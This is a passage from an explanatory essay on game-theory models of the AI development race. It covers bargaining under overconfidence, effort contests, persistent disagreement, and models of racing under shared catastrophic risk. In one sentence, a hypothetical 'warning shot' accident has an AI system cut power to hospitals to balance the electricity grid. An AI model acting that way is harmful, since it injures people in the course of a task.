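Slantchev and Tarar's model fits labs with secrets better than Fey and Ramsay's proof does, because no lab can make its rival pause. If the rival prefers to race, the lab has to offer it something better than racing. Fey and Ramsay's proof would fit if a regulator imposed a settlement whenever one lab asked for it.

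Slantchev and Tarar also claim that in their simplest model, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. This doesn't hold more generally. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, find that when either side can start a war, war can happen without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war. For example, if the two labs agree that their chances of winning are 80% and 20%, they will race if the only offer is an even split. If each lab puts its own chance at 65%, they can still make a deal.

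Neither side's main result covers labs that share all their information and still disagree. Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes a common prior, and they accept that some pairs of countries could go to war if they started with different beliefs that no information explained. They mention a 2004 model by Smith and Stam in which war is one possible result. The dice argument fails here because there is nothing left to learn from a rival's offer to bet. If one of the coaches from earlier has already watched her rival's runner and knows all about the rival's training method, the offer tells her nothing new.

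Fey and Ramsay show that fully rational players with different starting beliefs are mathematically equivalent to players who start with the same beliefs but process information badly. They prefer the second description because it explains where the disagreement comes from. Under either description, labs can race even if they have no secrets from each other.

Open disagreement can be easier to bargain over than secrets. If A knows that B gives itself an 80% chance, A knows that B wants at least 56, even if A thinks B is badly mistaken. The labs can then find a deal whenever the chances they give themselves add up to 1.36 or less, provided that each trusts the other to keep it. If the sum is higher, they can't reach one even by talking honestly about what they want.

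### Why confident labs may try less hard

A lab that refuses a deal because it expects to win won't necessarily race harder. Economists use a model called a *Tullock contest* to study how hard rivals try. In it, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, which is the same kind of smooth rule as in Jensen and colleagues' model. Effort means the resources a lab uses to improve its chance of winning, such as money for chips and researchers.

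Suppose that two equally good labs compete for a prize V, and each thinks that its own effort counts k times as much as it really does. If a lab puts in x and its rival puts in y, it believes that its odds are kx / (kx + y), and it expects to gain

V × kx / (kx + y) − x.

One more small unit of effort costs 1 and seems to add V × ky / (kx + y)² to the expected prize. The lab keeps adding effort until these are equal. Because the labs are identical, they end up with the same effort, so y can be replaced with x. This gives V × k / (x(1 + k)²) = 1, or

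x = Vk / (1 + k)².

If the prize is 100, each lab puts in 25 when k is 1 and nobody is overconfident. This matches the standard result in Hinnosaar (2018), *Optimal sequential contests*, where each of n equal players puts in (n − 1) / n² of the prize. Each lab's effort falls to 22.2 when k is 2 and to 18.75 when k is 3.

The labs try less hard because they think they need to do less to win. Suppose each puts in 25 units. A lab that judges its odds accurately would see that one more unit raises them from 50% to about 51%, a gain worth almost exactly as much as the unit itself. A lab with a k of 3 already believes its odds are 75%. It expects one more unit to raise them by only about 0.7 percentage points, so it starts cutting back, and so does its equally confident rival.

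The formula can also be written as V × p × (1 − p), where p is a lab's own estimate of its chance of winning. Effort is therefore highest when a lab thinks the contest is even, and falls as the lab becomes surer that it will win or lose. A lab that thought its effort was half as effective as it really was would also put in 22.2.

In the earlier bargaining example, labs with a k of 2 would each give themselves about a 67% chance of winning, just low enough to accept an even split. With a k of 3, they would give themselves a 75% chance and refuse every split. The race would continue, but more slowly, because they would put in a quarter less effort than accurate labs would.

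If only one lab is overconfident, it mostly hurts itself. With a k of 3 against an accurate rival, it puts in about 20.5 and the rival about 24.8. It believes it has a 71% chance of winning, but its actual chance is 45%. Lien, Zhao and Zheng report the same pattern in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*. They find that a player tries hardest when it has no bias, and that an accurate rival puts in at least as much as a biased player.

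If both labs have some bias, the more confident one doesn't always put in less effort than its rival. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) find that a player puts in less effort than its rival if its confidence is very low or very high, but more if its confidence is middling.

### When overconfidence speeds up the race

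The result changes when there are more than two labs. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that for n equally overconfident players, more overconfidence raises effort when k is below n − 1 and lowers it when k is above that. The table gives each lab's effort for a prize of 100, calculated for the simple case above.

| Number of labs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
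| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 21.3 |

A lab that accurately judges its chances against four equal rivals sees a 20% chance of winning and doesn't think the contest is worth much effort. If it overrates itself by a factor of 2, it thinks it has a 33% chance, which is closer to even, so extra effort seems more useful. When all five labs overrate themselves this much (k = 2), their total effort is 111, more than the prize is worth. Each lab still expects a profit of about 11, but on average each loses about 2.

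Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that overconfidence always increases the number of players who enter a contest, even when it makes everyone in the contest spend more. It can also deter players with accurate beliefs, who see that the others will spend too much for the contest to be worth joining. The labs in a race may then be more overconfident than the ones that stayed out.

The effect of overconfidence also depends on what the player is wrong about. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris compare their results with a 2011 model by Ludwig and colleagues, in which the overconfident player underestimates its cost of effort. That player tries harder, its accurate rival tries less hard, and total effort rises. For example, if one of two labs thinks its costs are half their true level, its effort is about 44 and its rival's is about 22, compared with 25 each if both were accurate.

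Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that this type of mistake is rare, because managers usually know what a prize is worth and what it costs to compete, and misjudge only their chances of winning. That may be less true of AI labs, which could easily underestimate how much work is left because they are trying to build something nobody has built before.

A different rule for choosing the winner can also reverse the result. In a 2010 model by Santos-Pinto, the player with the highest output wins, and output depends on both effort and luck. Under this rule, two equally overconfident players try harder as their confidence grows. Nobody knows which rule is closest to the AI race, so two confident labs might ease off, but we can't predict that they will.

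Experiments don't settle the matter. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris note that people in laboratory contests spend much more than the theory predicts. In their model, overconfidence can't explain this when there are only two players, so something else must be causing it.

### Spending more and skipping safety

Players in these contests give up the same amount for a given effort whether they win or lose. That fits money spent on chips well, but not skipped safety work. A lab's shortcuts matter only if it wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a lab that is confident of winning has more to lose by taking them.

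Another illustrative calculation shows how this could change the result for a crowded race. Five equal labs each consider skipping some safety tests to go 1% faster. Skipping them would make a lab's AI 0.7% less likely to be safe, and a lab that loses gets nothing. A lab that judges its chances accurately knows it has a 20% chance of winning. Going 1% faster would raise that chance by about 0.8%, to 20.16%, which is more than the 0.7% loss in safety, so the lab skips the tests. A lab with a k of 2 thinks it has a 33% chance, which going faster would raise by less than 0.7%, so it keeps the tests.

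Under these assumptions, overconfidence makes five labs spend more on the race but take fewer risks to win it. The second effect is weaker if going faster also creates dangers that a lab faces whether it wins or loses, such as an accident during training. In that respect, these dangers are like the money a lab spends on chips, which it also has to spend either way.

### Deals that nobody can enforce

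Even if every lab's odds of winning are low enough for a deal, the labs may still race. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and compares it to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

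The two labs face a similar problem if one can get ahead by secretly working during a pause. Suppose both accept that their odds of winning are 50%, so each prefers an even split, worth 47.5, to a race, worth 35. If a secret head start would raise a lab's odds to 70% and racing still carried a 30% chance of disaster, cheating would be worth 49, so each lab would be tempted to break a deal that both prefer to racing. This example leaves out whether they could detect cheating in time and what they could do about it.

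An agreement to pause now and share the prize later can fail even if nobody cheats during the pause. Fearon describes a declining power that goes to war because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The agreement could create the same fear.

For example, suppose two labs are equal today, but both expect that by the end of the pause one of them will have a 90% chance of winning because it is building more data centres. Racing would then be worth 63 to the stronger lab, so it would demand at least that much of the 95, whatever it had promised earlier. The weaker lab would get at most 32, which is less than the 35 that racing today is worth to it, so it races, even though the two labs agree about the danger and about their odds now and later.

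## Why shared evidence can leave the disagreement standing

Two labs that are too confident of winning to make a deal could show each other their evidence and see whether their estimates of their chances move closer together. Under the right conditions, honest discussion must close the gap completely. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

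Something is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their opinions and trust each other have common knowledge of those opinions.

### Tossing a coin in private

Aumann's example of a coin that may be biased works like the first pair of running coaches. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and estimates it at one third. When they compare these estimates, both return to one half.

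They learn less if neither knows how many tosses the other had. An estimate of two-thirds for heads could come from a single head or from three heads and a tail, so the listener may give more weight to their own tosses. The theorem implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging revised estimates. Similarly, a lab that hears its rival claim a 70% chance of winning can't tell from the number how much evidence is behind it.

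Two labs can also disagree when each knows the other's estimate. In another example adapted from Aumann, a race is in one of four equally likely situations, and lab A wins in the first and the fourth. A can tell only whether the race is in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. Lab B can tell only whether it is in the fourth. If the race is in the first, A puts its own chance of winning at one half, B puts A's chance at one third, and each can work out the other's estimate. They still disagree because B thinks the race could be in the third situation, where A wouldn't know B's estimate.

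A and B would come to agree if they announced their figures in turn. If B says "one third", A learns that the race isn't in the fourth situation. In the third situation, A would then know that it was going to lose, so if A still says "one half", B can rule out the third situation too, and B's figure also becomes one half.

### Where rival labs break the conditions

Labs may not start with the same beliefs. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational reason to disagree. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. But he didn't consider this evidence conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic mistakes. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't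 fit what they already think.

A lab that has spent years on one way of building AI may trust its approach as a coach trusts her own training method, or it may simply be ignoring bad news.

Labs are also unlikely to have common knowledge of each other's honest opinions, because a lab that wants a larger share of a deal has a reason to overstate its chances of winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic. It adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also keep honest opinions from becoming common knowledge.

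### The same news, read the same way

Two labs that start with different estimates of who will win can react to news in the same way and still disagree. In an invented example, lab A gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning, while lab B gives A only 0.3 and itself 0.7. Both then see a public test result that they agree is twice as likely if A will win as if B will.

A put its odds of winning at 7 to 3. Doubling the first number makes them 14 to 3, a probability of about 0.82. B put A's odds at 3 to 7, which become 6 to 7, or about 0.46. The table shows this case and what happens if the evidence is stronger.

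| How much likelier the evidence is if A wins | A's chance, according to A | A's chance, according to B | B's chance, according to B | Sum of the labs' own odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence yet | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 2 times | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| 3 times | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| 10 times | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.15 |

In the earlier bargaining example, a deal was possible only if the labs' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to no more than about 1.36. Evidence that is twice as likely if A wins as if B wins leaves them just short of a deal, because together they would want 95.3 from a deal worth 95. Evidence that is three times as likely lowers their combined demands to about 92, so they could make a deal if A got roughly two thirds.

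The gap closes only because both labs come to see A as the favourite. If the next piece of news favours B just as strongly, it cancels out the first and the labs go back to 0.7 and 0.3. A race in which the lead keeps changing can therefore produce a lot of news without bringing the labs closer to agreement.

### The same news, read differently

The labs in the table agree about what the evidence means. Suppose instead that they disagree, and that A releases a model with a record score after spending heavily on chips. A thinks this release is twice as likely if A is going to win as if it isn't. B thinks that only a lab short of ideas would spend so much, so it considers the release twice as likely if B is going to win as if it isn't. Each lab now gives itself a 0.82 chance of winning, and the sum of the two probabilities rises from 1.40 to 1.65. After a second such release, each gives itself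 0.90 and the sum is 1.81. Even if B ignored the first release, the sum would rise to 1.52.

More evidence may not show which lab is reading it correctly. Economists often defend the common prior by arguing that people who watch the same events for long enough will end up with the same beliefs. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can fail if people are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

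Two labs comparing benchmark results can illustrate the paper's main example. Lab A believes its models will beat Lab B's on 70% of tests if A is going to win the race, and on 30% if B is. Lab B thinks the figures are 74% and 26%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the tests have nothing to do with who will win, in which case A's models could beat B's on any percentage of them.

After an enormous number of tests, A's models have won 70%. Lab A had predicted exactly this result if it was going to win the race, so it becomes almost certain of victory. Lab B had predicted either 74% or 26%, depending on who was going to win, and after so many tests it can't put the difference down to luck. It concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to its original 0.7 probability of winning, so the labs' probabilities of their own victory add up to about 1.7. Both labs have followed the rules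 of probability, and they agree that A will win 70% of future tests, but they disagree about whether those results help predict who will win the race.

Lasting disagreement doesn't always prevent a deal. If A's models had won 74% of the tests, B would have become almost certain of losing, while A would have distrusted the tests and still given itself a 0.7 chance of winning. The labs' estimates of their own chances would then have added up to only about 0.7.

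A real lab is unlikely to abandon its benchmarks because of four percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the result depends on how likely people think big surprises are. If they think the chance of a surprise falls very quickly with its size, as on a bell curve, a little uncertainty about the evidence causes only a little disagreement. If they think the chance falls more slowly, a little uncertainty can cause a large disagreement. In that case, their beliefs may grow close, stay close for a long time and then separate again as people start to use finer details in the data.

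Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a university president deciding on a promotion. She has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, so three papers there impress her and five impress her more. If the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, if a lab won every benchmark by a huge margin, its rivals might conclude that something was wrong with the benchmarks.

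### Each lab expects the evidence to prove it right

Labs that agree about how a test works should both expect it to reduce their disagreement, though each will expect the other to change its beliefs more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove this for people who start with different beliefs and update them correctly. The result always holds for a question with two possible answers, such as which of two labs will win.

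Suppose lab A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while lab B puts A's chance at 0.3. They are about to run a test whose result will favour the eventual winner two times out of three. A thinks there is about a 57% chance that the result will favour A, which would raise B's estimate of A's chance to 0.46. Otherwise, B's estimate would fall to 0.18. A therefore expects B's estimate to rise from 0.30 to about 0.34 on average. By the same reasoning, B expects A's estimate to fall from 0.70 to about 0.66. Neither lab expects its own estimate to change on average, because a lab that expected such a change should revise its estimate now.

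A more accurate test strengthens the effect. If the test favoured the eventual winner nine times out of ten, A would expect B's estimate of A's chance of winning to rise to about 0.54 on average. Both labs would expect the gap to shrink from 0.40 to 0.16, which would be small enough for a deal. Two confident rivals might both want to pay for a good public test of whose approach works better, because each expects the result to bring the other closer to its own view.

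Kartik and colleagues point out that a particular result can still widen the gap, even if both sides expected it to narrow. For example, A might give itself a 95% chance of winning while B gives A 80% and itself 20%, so the chances the labs give themselves add up to only 115%. B then announces a breakthrough that both labs consider nine times as likely if B is going to win as if A is. A's chance of winning falls to 68% in A's view and 31% in B's, so the chances they give themselves now add up to 137%. Before the breakthrough they mostly agreed that A would win and could have made a deal, but now each thinks it is the favourite and they can't.

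### Waiting for the rival to come round

A lab that expects the next few months to prove it right has a reason to put off a deal. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, compares this to buying a used car from a friend. The buyer may do better to let the friend look for other buyers first, because the friend will come back with more realistic expectations.

In Yildiz's model, two people bargain over a dollar. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer, and the other accepts it or waits for another round. The dollar loses a little value with each delay. Making offers gives a player bargaining power, and both players overestimate how often they will make them. Yildiz measures their optimism by adding the two players' estimates of their own chances and subtracting one, so the labs that each put their own chance at 0.7 have an optimism of 0.4.

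Optimism by itself doesn't cause a long delay in this model. With only one round left, it could easily prevent a deal, as it did between the two labs whose race settled everything. But when bargaining can go on for many rounds, the players hold out only if they expect each other to learn. Otherwise, a player who waits will face the same stubborn opponent next time and gain little.

The players learn more slowly as they gain experience. Suppose that both start with an optimism of 0.4, hold their beliefs as firmly as if they had already seen ten rounds, and lose 1% of the dollar with each delay. Under the model's equations, they wait seven rounds before agreeing. They agree then because it is no longer worth waiting for the other to change their mind, even though they still disagree about their chances. The odds they give themselves still add up to about 1.24, and their optimism wouldn't become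 too small to matter until round 386.

If two labs that disagree about who will win held their beliefs as firmly as if they had seen 100 rounds, they would make a deal immediately. Stubborn labs might therefore reach a deal sooner than labs open to persuasion. A steady supply of important news could also delay a deal, because each lab would keep hoping that the next result would convince the other.

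Waiting is much more dangerous for labs than for Yildiz's players. A lab that keeps racing while it waits adds to the chance of disaster, and the race may end before anyone changes their mind. Deadlines may not help much either. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011), a later review, reports that when a deadline is near, optimistic players put off agreement until just before it. Labs don't know when their last chance to make a deal will be, so they could easily wait too long.

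### Working harder to win the argument

A lab that hopes to persuade its rival might also try to produce the evidence sooner. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi, 2024) examines this in a team of two engineers who work on a new product over two periods. One believes working harder makes a breakthrough more likely. Her colleague thinks any effort is a waste of time. An early breakthrough would prove him wrong and get him to join in, which would also benefit her.

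The optimist therefore works harder at the start than she would with a colleague who already agreed with her. If she values a colleague's success as much as her own, and would put in 0.4 units of effort alongside another optimist, she puts in 0.56 alongside the sceptic. When two engineers believe in different methods, both work harder at the start.

Bonomi says this incentive to persuade fails when each side is better off if the other doesn't succeed, as rival labs often are. Suppose the colleague's success instead hurt the optimist half as much as her own success helped her. Bonomi's formula would then put her effort at 0.32, below the original 0.4, because her breakthrough would show the colleague what works.

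A lab has reasons both to share and to withhold evidence that its method works. The evidence may convince a rival to accept a smaller share of a deal, but the rival may also copy the method and catch up. The positive version of Bonomi's argument fits safety research better. A lab that believes in a safety technique benefits when labs that doubted it adopt it, since a rival's disaster would harm everyone.

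### When experts compared notes

Studies of real people show how persistent disagreement about AI can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 AI specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents carry out a study together. The institute ran this one in April and May 2023, after a tournament the year before had shown large differences between specialists and generalists.

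*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that a collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics "yielded little convergence", and attributes the dispute mainly to different forecasts and ideas about cause and effect. The result fits the idea that disagreement can survive shared evidence, but few people took part, and it doesn't show whether they had different starting beliefs or were just reluctant to change their minds.

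Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after taking part in such projects. About 34% described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held.

Experts also differ widely in larger surveys. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and about half from uncertainty in each expert's own forecasts. Most of the panel's forecasts are also for much slower progress than heads of AI labs expect when they warn that superintelligence is close.

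The disagreement is smaller for events in the near future. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long it would take a human expert. The longest at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 3 among the public.

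The groups disagreed much more about when AI would manage tasks that take eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These groups nearly agreed about the next set of data but disagreed about what would follow, like the labs that expect the same future test results.

### Where the experts' arguments part

Koçak and colleagues also looked for the exact points on which people disagree. They used several language models to break down guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, in episodes from 2018 to March 2026, into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

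About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Values accounted for only 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

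These speakers chose what to say in public, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objections to 196. The larger problem is settling the disputes the study identifies. Koçak and colleagues expect new evidence to help with forecasts, and research to narrow disagreements about causes. But people who disagree about causes may also disagree about what the new evidence means, as the two labs did about the expensive model. Koçak and colleagues think evidence may help onlookers more than the people arguing.

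All of these studies are about danger and timing. Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about who will build it, so their disagreement doesn't show that the labs' estimates of their own odds of winning add up to too much for a deal. LeCun addressed the race more directly when he argued that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so at least one senior person at a developer doubted that the race would have a lasting winner.

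## When evidence of danger changes the incentive to race

Two labs that disagree about who will win may still agree that the race is dangerous. Whether growing evidence of danger slows them down depends on how each lab expects its rival to respond if it stops, because a lab that stops can still suffer from a disaster its rival causes.

### A loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race that the prospect of disaster doesn't slow. Two players, mainly meant to represent rival countries, can each deploy AGI at any moment. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability q, the system is safe, and the player who deployed it gets the prize, V, while the other gets nothing. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer a loss, D.

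Going first is therefore worth

qV − (1 − q)D − I,

and letting the rival go first is worth

−(1 − q)D.

Both amounts include the same expected loss from a disaster, so this loss cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever qV is more than I, so a player deploys once the prize V is more than I / q. But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is more than (I + (1 − q)D) / q.

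Suppose the cost is 10, q is 0.8 and D is 100. A prize of 12.5 is enough to make a player deploy, but the player needs 37.5 to break even. If the prize is 30, a player expects to lose 6 by going first and 20 by letting its rival go first. Both therefore rush to deploy, though both would be better off if neither did. The ten firms in the example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work stayed in a losing race for the same reason.

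If the disaster were twice as bad, with a D of 200, the break-even prize would rise to 62.5 and the trigger would stay at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region" and argues that it widens as D grows. The formal statement subtracts the values in the wrong order, but the break-even prize minus the trigger does grow with D.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first expects to survive because its rival fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −(1 − q)D, so no terms cancel. If q is the chance that a first strike succeeds, the same numbers give a trigger of 37.5, which rises to 62.5 if the war were twice as bad.

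### How bad and how likely

Tan writes that higher catastrophic risk doesn't deter the race. "Risk" can mean how bad a disaster would be or how likely it is, and only the severity cancels out. The table shows both, using Tan's formulas and a cost of 10.

| Chance that the system is safe (q) | Shared loss (D) | Prize that triggers deployment | Break-even prize | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
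| 0.8 | 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 220 | 200 |

Evidence that lowers q from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the trigger to 20, so a prize of 15 is no longer worth rushing for. The same evidence raises the break-even prize much more, so a player that still deploys is making a far worse bet than before.

Even evidence about how likely a disaster is has little effect if the prize is large enough. A player keeps racing until q falls below one third if the prize is 30, and until q falls below 1% if the prize is 1,000. With the larger prize, the player would rather deploy a system with a 98% chance of causing a disaster than let its rival deploy an equally dangerous one.

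Tan also assumes that q grows with time spent on safety research, though each extra year adds less. If four years of research had raised q to 0.8, another four would raise it to 0.96. If the prize is 30, D is 100, each player is equally likely to deploy first, and we ignore any loss from the delay, two players who both waited those extra years could expect about 5 each, compared with a loss of 6 from going first today. But neither player can choose this outcome alone, and Tan's comparison of going first with going second doesn't include it.

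### Charging the winner or paying the loser

Tan suggests two ways to raise the trigger. The first is to penalize the player that deploys an unsafe system but not its rival, so that the penalty doesn't cancel out. If q is 0.8 and D is 100, a penalty of 50 would double the trigger to 25. A penalty of 200, twice the shared loss, would raise it to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players taken together.

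Nobody could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that players pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, however, players pay the penalty only when the system is unsafe. The deposit scheme matches the formula only if inspectors certify every safe system and no unsafe ones.

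The other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. A 40% share again raises the trigger to 62.5. If the players split the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first, since whoever does has to pay the cost of deployment. Gan divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger a lab imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A penalty reduces the second and prize-sharing reduces the third, but neither makes a lab more patient.

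Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race unless it led governments to impose penalties or prize-sharing. One example is a system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such an accident might convince both players that D is larger, but this wouldn't change the trigger. Tan's conclusion is too strong, because an accident can also lower the players' estimates of q, which raises the trigger. The increase may be too small to matter when the prize is very large, and Tan finds that a larger D can even speed up players who each think they are the safer one.

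Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. This is consistent with the theory, but also with the people in charge not believing the warnings.

### When firms can choose their speed

Tan's players compare only going first with going second. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time. They find that constant racing can stop being an equilibrium if the danger is great enough.

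A firm's capability is the total development it has done. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. A disaster can happen at any moment while either firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, can rise as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

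Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold advance at the same speed as safety. If they are both slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind the other, it develops at full speed until it draws level, while the leader chooses how far above the threshold to go before it pauses.

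The outcome depends on where the hazard lies relative to two boundaries:

lower boundary = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the profit growth a firm gets from its own full-speed development, and β is the growth it loses when its rival develops at full speed. If the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

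The numerical example is easier to follow if one unit of time is ten years. Full-speed development adds 20 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and takes 10 from its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. The boundaries are also 5% and 10%.

| Hazard from racing | What can last |
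| --- | --- |
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

When the hazard is below 5%, racing together adds more to the firms' profits than the danger takes away, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. Between 5% and 10%, both prefer to pace together, but a firm whose rival always races should race too, because dropping to half speed reduces its growth by 10 percentage points. Above 10%, the firm in front gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

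In the example, the hazard is 9%. Two firms that start level on the threshold each expect future profits worth 4.0 times their current annual profit if they both pace, and about 3.4 times if they both race. Suppose instead that one firm is on the threshold and leads its rival by one year of full-speed work. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth about 3.7 times the leader's annual profit if the rival then paces too, but 3.40 times if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45 times, so the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

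Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. In this model, the danger depends on the more capable firm, so a firm can reduce it by slowing down only if it is ahead. Two labs that both think they are ahead would therefore each see a benefit in slowing down, while a lab that suspects its rival secretly has a better model would see none. Fudenberg and Koh don't examine this kind of disagreement, because both firms in their model know the danger and, in the main version, each other's capability.

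### When the evidence arrives late

Firms that are too far past the threshold may not stop even if the danger is high enough to make pacing possible, because during a pause they lose growth and their existing systems remain dangerous. If the hazard in the example is a flat 9% a year everywhere above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two level firms should pause only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. Evidence that persuades firms to slow down when they first cross the threshold might therefore fail to persuade them a few years later.

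Secret progress also makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm learns about its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can then break a pact to pace, build a lead before its rival notices, and still have that lead when the rival starts racing too.

How long a delay pacing can withstand depends on the hazard. With the same growth and discount rates, a flat hazard of 6% a year can support pacing only if the delay is no more than about ten and a half months. At 9%, the limit is about six years. Pacing can't last with any delay, however short, if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and it can last with any delay if the hazard is above the upper boundary. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models. Such tracking would matter most when the hazard is only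 a little above the lower boundary.

### From a dilemma to a question of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler model of two countries. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

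The table shows your payoffs if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. These numbers are only an illustration.

| | Rival goes at the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You go at the normal pace | 60 | 44 − c |
| You accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If your rival goes at the normal pace, accelerating gains you 16 and loses you c. When c is below 16, accelerating is always better, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 16, you do best by matching your rival, as in the coordination game. In general, the threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

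A smaller danger can be enough if the countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round and a country can respond to cheating by accelerating from then on. Suppose c is 10 and we ignore any money the countries earn along the way. A cheater can get the 16 it hopes to gain only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Once the rival responds, both countries are accelerating, so the danger remains. Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 10 / 16, or 62.5%. If c were only 2, that chance would have to be below 12.5%.

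The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took their opponent's previous choice into account. People would do this in a coordination game, but they might also do it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from this result which game the players thought they were playing.

### What happens if a lab doesn't race

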